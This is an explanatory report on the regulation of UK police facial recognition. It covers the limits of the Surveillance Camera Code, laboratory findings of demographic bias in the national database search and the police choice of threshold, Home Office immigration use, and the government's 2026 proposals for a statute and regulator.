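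The Code does not bind shops, most other private companies or householders, though they can adopt it voluntarily. This is a large gap because, as Webster points out, the police own very few of the cameras they rely on. Much of their footage comes from councils, shops and doorbell cameras.

The commissioner's statutory functions are to encourage compliance with the Code, review how it works and give advice about it. They do not include any power to inspect a force, demand documents or order changes. If a force ignores the Code, the commissioner can write to the chief constable or raise the matter publicly, including in an annual report to Parliament.

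Even this limited oversight nearly ended. In 2023 the Conservative government introduced a second version of its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have abolished both posts and the Code. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees covert surveillance, would have taken over the work on DNA and fingerprints. The duty to promote the Code would have ended, because ministers thought it overlapped with the ICO's work.

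Fraser Sampson left the post in October 2023, while Parliament was considering the bill. Tony Eastaugh then served as interim commissioner until August 2024. The bill fell in May 2024, when Parliament closed for the general election, so the law still required a commissioner. The post remained without a permanent holder until 2025, when Webster, a professor at the University of Stirling who studies surveillance, took it up. The new Labour government's Data (Use and Access) Act left both the office and the Code in place.

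### Bias in the Police National Database search

Cognitec makes the software that police use to search faces on the Police National Database. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software in the winter of 2023.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search for them among about 180,000 custody images from the Met. The custody images were split evenly between women and men of Asian, Black and White ethnicity. The database held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

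The software nearly always ranked the right person first when they were in the database. The problem arose when they were absent, because anyone it returned was then a false match.

The table shows how often the software found the right person at each similarity threshold, and how often it returned at least one false match when that person was absent.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match: everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
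|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for White women. The false match rate for Black men was only 0.4%. Searches for people under 42 also produced more false matches than searches for older people. At 0.90, the software produced no false matches, but it found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, 91% of the White people and 87% of the Black people.

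A false match puts the person in the custody photograph at risk, because they could become a suspect. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches, although they accounted for about 1% of the arrests. The laboratory also found that the mix of people the police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

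These figures may not match the error rates in real investigations. The test photographs were mostly of good quality, while the police often search with CCTV stills, and the real database is about 100 times larger than the one used in the test. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the exact rate for them is uncertain. The test also did not measure how many errors officers catch when they check the results.

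#### Who knew, and who set the threshold

The laboratory gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024. Ministers learned of the bias that October, and the final report arrived in April 2025, according to a written answer to Parliament by the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026), in *Police*.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Internal NPCC papers obtained by Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the NPCC raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from about 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500.

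This is a large loss, and some of the missing matches would have helped to solve crimes. But others would have been false, and the published figures do not show how many. The police had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned because of a false match.

Jones (2026) explained in a second answer titled *Police* that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the NPCC's behalf, and that the Home Office does not issue guidance on it. But under *Bridges* a force cannot delegate its equality duty, so each chief constable presumably remains responsible for the effects of a threshold that a colleague chose.

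The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that at the setting the police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, this happens only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. This suggests that the police use a threshold in that range, where the differences between groups are substantial.

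#### What the regulators did

The Home Office published the findings on 4 December 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) followed the next day. Emily Keaney, the deputy commissioner, said that the ICO had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and called this "disappointing". The ICO asked the Home Office for urgent clarity before deciding what to do. It could have demanded answers with an information notice, but it announced only a request. In March 2026 Biometric Update reported that the ICO was still examining the matter.

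The late disclosure also shows a limit of the ICO's audits. In August 2025 the ICO gave South Wales and Gwent police a high rating for retrospective searches, three months before it heard about the bias in the national database that all forces can search. Forces must consult the ICO about high risks before they start using a system, but this duty does not clearly apply when a later test finds a problem.

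Webster could do even less. He told Wilding and Boffey that "meaningful oversight requires transparency" and asked the Home Office to consider how regulators would learn of bias promptly in future. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, was more critical and concluded that the police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

The police relied mainly on human checks. They reissued training and guidance on checking possible matches, and the NPCC updated its equality assessments. The Home Office asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, to investigate with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets standards for forensic work. The inspectors were to look for any wrongful arrests and planned to start by the end of March 2026.

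#### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia, as part of a £26 million national facial recognition system. It says it chose the supplier through an open competition that included tests of the bidders' algorithms. In late March 2026 the police had not yet tested the new system in operation, and the government had not decided when to roll it out.

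Updating the old software might also have helped. The database was using version 5.5 when 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias.

The National Physical Laboratory found that the police can use the Idemia algorithm "at settings with no statistically significant bias", in Jones's words. But the old algorithm had a setting with no false matches for any group in the laboratory's test, and the police had already abandoned a higher threshold because it produced too few leads. Whether the replacement is fairer in practice will depend on how many people it finds at the settings without significant bias, and whether the chief constable who sets the threshold keeps to them.

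## The Home Office and the move to a statutory framework

The Home Office pays for much of the facial recognition technology in policing, uses facial recognition to enforce immigration law, and is writing the legislation that will govern it, so the department has its own interest in how strict the new rules are. On 4 November 2026 it proposed a statute, a regulator with enforcement powers, and a statutory code for the police.

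### Paying for the technology

The Home Office has put £11 million into vans for live facial recognition (LFR), as well as funding the £26 million national system for retrospective searches. According to its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), this will triple the number of vans available to forces in England and Wales. Liberty, however, gives a figure of 40 new vans, up from ten. If the 40 are in addition to the original ten, the total would be five times as large.

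Both figures could be right if they start from different baselines. The ten may be only the vans the Home Office had already funded. If forces had about 20, including vans they had bought themselves, another 40 would triple the fleet to 60. The Home Office gave no starting number in its announcement, so this is only a guess.

### The Home Office's own use

The Home Office's Immigration Enforcement teams can also use LFR. The department updated its policy on 8 October 2026 and published a data protection impact assessment two weeks later. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) summarises both documents. Each deployment needs a specific justification and a restricted watchlist, and officers may not take enforcement action based on an automated alert alone.

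The policy covers criminal investigations and administrative work (looking for people who may have breached immigration rules without committing a crime). Criminal investigations fall under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, with the same "strictly necessary" test that the police must meet. Administrative work falls under Part 2 of the Act and the UK GDPR, the general data protection law, which has its own limits on biometric data.

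This could decide whether the new statute covers the Home Office's own cameras. In its consultation, the department proposed to regulate only "law enforcement purposes" as defined in Part 3, which concern crime and threats to public security. Administrative immigration work would mostly fall outside that definition. The November proposals extend to other public bodies, but only when they are doing law enforcement or certain safeguarding work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Unless the bill defines law enforcement more widely, the gap may remain.

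Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the policy "yet another massive expansion" and said that looking for people suspected of administrative breaches was fundamentally different from looking for criminals. The3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, was worried about the records behind the watchlists and pointed to past errors in eVisas, the digital proof of a person's immigration status. If the Home Office builds a watchlist from a faulty record, officers could wrongly stop someone even when the software identifies them correctly. According to The Dispute Index, Computer Weekly asked the department how it finds and corrects such errors but got no reply.

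The Home Office has already tried LFR at the ferry port in Holyhead, north Wales, according to Harkness's *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (2026). IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the Home Office was also considering deployments at transport hubs and public events. The Guardian and Liberty revealed the wider plans on 4 November, the day the Home Office announced its new safeguards.

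### From roundtables to a bill

Labour ministers spent about a year gathering views before they proposed anything. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) records that Diana Johnson, the policing minister until September 2025, made a statement in Parliament and held a session with parliamentarians. The department also held roundtables with police, regulators, researchers, campaigners and industry. The government launched the consultation with a ministerial statement on 4 December 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025). In that statement, the government acknowledged "legitimate concerns" but said it wanted to support adoption of the technology.

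Expanding police use of facial recognition was one of the main reasons for legislating. Sarah Jones, Johnson's successor, wrote in the consultation's foreword that the police could already use the technology lawfully, but needed a more specific framework to use it "at significantly greater scale". Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch replied that if the government took its consultation seriously, it would halt police use until it had the results instead of funding more, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Liberty saw the consultation as "a great opportunity to influence the creation of these laws" and urged the public to respond.

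The Home Office asked 17 questions. The main choices were:

- **Technologies:** whether to cover only biometric tools, such as face, voice and gait recognition, or also software that infers emotions and behaviour or tracks clothing, bags and vehicles. It also asked whether new types could come under the law without Parliament considering each one.
- **Purposes:** whether the seriousness of the harm should determine when the police can use a tool, and how to measure seriousness.
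- **Authorisation:** which uses need a more senior officer's approval, and whether any need permission from an independent body.
- **Other databases:** when the police should be able to search passport and immigration photographs.
- **Oversight:** whether one body should do the work, and which of 12 possible powers it should have.
- **Bias:** what rules that body should set on testing and use.

The consultation's question about other databases could affect the most people. Home Office staff can already search passport and immigration photographs for the police, but only for serious crime, national security or the protection of life, and only after the police have exhausted less intrusive options. The consultation raised the possibility of changing the systems to let law enforcement run these searches itself. The passport database includes people who have never been arrested, and the government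 keeps their photographs for 80 years. In an ICO survey, 68% of people were at least somewhat comfortable with police searches of passport photographs.

In January 2026, before the consultation closed, the government published a white paper on police reform that proposed a National Police Service to buy technology centrally for forces. The King's Speech on 13 May announced a Police Reform Bill that would create the service and contain the facial recognition framework. The Home Office had promised to respond to the consultation within 12 weeks of its close on 12 February, but took nearly nine months.

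### What the evidence supports

The Home Office commissioned a nationally representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. It found that two in three supported police use of facial recognition, but their views varied with the tool:

| How acceptable is police use? | Retrospective | Live, for crime | Live, for vulnerable people | Operator-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always or usually | 81% | 59% | 66% | 50% |
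| Sometimes | 16% | 29% | 26% | 34% |
| Never | 1% | 8% | 5% | 11% |
| Don't know | 2% | 4% | 4% | 5% |

People were least comfortable with the handheld app. Acceptance of LFR also varied by offence, from 89% for murder to 76% for burglary, theft and robbery and 56% for antisocial behaviour. These answers are useful for deciding which offences should qualify, but they do not settle how many passers-by the police may scan to find one shoplifter.

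The consultation drew 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email. EconoTimes reported that the Home Office did not treat them as representative of public opinion. That was the right decision, because people choose whether to answer a government consultation, and many who do belong to organisations with a position to defend. Their arguments are more useful than a count of who agreed. The department also held discussions with under-represented groups and published the findings separately.

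The Home Office cited the Croydon pilot, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, as evidence that the cameras reduce crime. The Met reported 173 arrests, a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year, and a 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls.

A before-and-after comparison can show that crime fell while the cameras were there, but not that the cameras caused the fall. Crime might have been falling across London anyway. Officers had to be nearby to respond to alerts, and their presence alone could have deterred offenders. Some offenders may have moved to other streets. If the Met chose Croydon after an unusually bad year, crime there would probably have fallen somewhat in any case.

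A better test would compare Croydon with similar town centres without cameras, over the same months. The Met's planned expansion to the West End and Soho gives it another chance to run such a test, provided it chooses the comparison areas in advance.

The arrests are stronger evidence because they followed from alerts. But officers would have caught some of these people without the cameras, and they made only about one arrest for every 2,700 faces that passed.

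### The November 2026 proposals

In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government said it would legislate to give "specific powers and obligations" to the bodies it authorises to use these technologies. The police would then no longer have to rely on the common law for their power to use LFR. The framework would also cover similar technologies, including ones that do not exist yet.

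The statute would require police use to be proportionate and "intelligence led". The Home Office explained that this means using facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. With watchlists as long as the Met's, this may limit LFR as little as the similar test in the College's guidance does.

The word "wanted" may also cover less than the police do now. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching civil orders or notification requirements. The other 79 were apparently not wanted for anything. Missing people aren't wanted either, but the College's guidance allows forces to look for them. Unless the bill uses a broader word, the law will stop some current uses.

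Under the proposals, every technology that law enforcement uses would need rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. Present policy on bias leaves out software that a force buys with its own money. The new retrospective algorithm, which the Home Office describes as "without bias", will be available to forces from 2027. But a fair result also depends on the threshold the police choose, as the national database showed.

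A new statutory code would set rules that "all forces must abide by", which sounds stronger than the current duty to have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code. The government would write the statutory code in consultation with the new regulator. A separate code would cover shops and other businesses that use facial recognition to tackle crime.

The regulator would take over and expand existing oversight roles, check compliance and advise ministers on new technologies. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a tool. A force that defied the injunction would be in contempt of court, but the regulator would first have to persuade a judge to grant it. The ICO can already issue an enforcement notice without going to court, although a force can appeal. The consultation had suggested that the new body might issue its own compliance notices, as the Forensic Science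 Regulator can. Such notices would suit ordinary breaches better than injunctions.

### Where the respondents disagree

#### Which tools and organisations to cover

The original plan covered law enforcement only. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted a law based on what a tool does, whatever technology it uses. This law would cover any tool that identifies, monitors, profiles or draws inferences about people for law enforcement, and any public body that enforces the law, including councils, the tax authority and the benefits department. Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, went further and argued that police and private users should meet the same standards in public spaces.

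The government moved towards JUSTICE's position by including other public bodies. It partly accepted Page's argument, but gave businesses a separate code. The argument for separate codes is that shops have no power of arrest and work under different law. But the police rely heavily on private cameras, so a weak code for shops could affect the evidence that reaches a police investigation.

#### How serious the crime must be

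Jones said she would not expect the police to use LFR over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Offences such as shoplifting and drug possession are harder cases. In June 2026 digital rights organisations sent the Home Office a joint letter calling for strict legal limits on police use of the technology and setting out what they considered the "minimum, necessary" human rights protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

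The rules on keeping DNA and fingerprints already depend partly on a list of qualifying offences, including sexual and violent crimes, terrorism and burglary. Parliament could set a similar list for LFR, which would be clear to the public and easy to check. But it would stop the police from searching for some people wanted by the courts for lesser offences, which is one of their main uses of LFR. The government has so far proposed a general test of proportionality, which leaves more to the police's judgment.

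#### Who should give permission

In its consultation, the Home Office favoured more senior approval for some uses and asked whether an independent body should ever decide. Independent approval would address the objection that the police authorise their own use of the technology, but requiring it for every deployment would be slow and might become a formality. Independent approval would make more sense for the most intrusive uses, such as searches of passport photographs or cameras at a protest. The November announcement did not settle who would authorise which uses.

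The consultation did not rule out cameras at protests. It suggested police might justify searching protest footage after a violent assault or serious damage, and asked whether using the technology before a protest could be acceptable if it helped keep the event safe.

#### What the regulator should be able to do

Webster (2026) called for a "meaningful regulatory regime" in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, and has pressed for powers of audit, inspection and compliance. The ICO welcomed clearer rules but said that data protection law must remain central. If it does, the promised single oversight body will not be the only regulator, and a force could comply with the new code but still face action from the ICO. The consultation also proposed to build on the Forensic Science Regulator's role without changing how forensic science is regulated, so the boundary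 between that role and the new body's also needs to be settled.

Police and industry representatives supported legislation for different reasons from campaigners. Alex Murray, the director of PoliceAI, said a clearer framework would help forces adopt the technology consistently and with public confidence. Sue Daley of techUK said its members wanted clear, consistent regulation because long-term public support depended on it. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) also treated a new law as urgent, but because the government was planning more deployments of an intrusive technology. A vague statute could satisfy the police and industry representatives while giving campaigners very little.

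#### What Webster still wants to know

Webster supported the November proposals but found them short of detail. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked:

- which safeguards will be in the Act and which in the code
- how the law will measure necessity and proportionality
- who will decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable
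- what meaningful oversight will involve in practice
- how national technical and operational standards will emerge
- who will make businesses comply, and how
- whether the regulator will have enough resources.

How the rules are divided between the Act and the code may matter most. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) recommended putting general rules, oversight and key safeguards in the Act, and the details in secondary legislation, which the government can update more quickly. This is sensible for technical standards, but MPs can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation as a whole, whereas they can amend a bill line by line. If the limits on watchlists and locations are only in a code, a later government could loosen them with much less scrutiny.

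### The National Police Service and the bill

The government also plans to merge the College of Policing into the National Police Service and abolish police and crime commissioners. This would affect most of the present guidance. The bill would have to transfer or replace the College's power to issue statutory codes, and another body would have to take over Authorised Professional Practice, including the LFR guidance. If the new service did so, the organisation that buys facial recognition for forces would also write the advice on when to use it, which would make an independent regulator more important.

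Central buying could still improve compliance. The service could refuse to supply products that fail a bias test, or attach conditions that the College and the NPCC have no power to impose. Webster has seen forces work differently at recent LFR deployments, and common equipment and training might reduce those differences. But a bad central decision would affect every force, as the threshold for the national database search already does.

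The government plans to replace police and crime commissioners with mayors or boards of local council leaders. The College's guidance instructs forces to consult commissioners, so it would need updating. The new regulator could check whether a force follows the law, but it would not replace a local politician who can ask whether residents want facial recognition cameras at all.

No clauses yet show how the government will handle any of this. On 17 November 2026 Webster was still waiting for ministers to introduce the Police Reform Bill, and no report of its introduction had appeared by early December.

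The Commons Home Affairs Committee, chaired by the Conservative MP Karen Bradley, opened an inquiry into facial recognition, AI and other police technology on 25 November (*New inquiry*, 2026). It will look at whether central buying would bring benefits faster and at lower cost. The committee noted that an earlier attempt to modernise the Police National Database had failed to meet acceptable "time, cost and quality standards". It also asked what governance would keep police use of technology proportionate and maintain public confidence. Written evidence is due by 3 February 2027, so if ministers introduce the bill before then, MPs could debate it while the committee is still collecting evidence.
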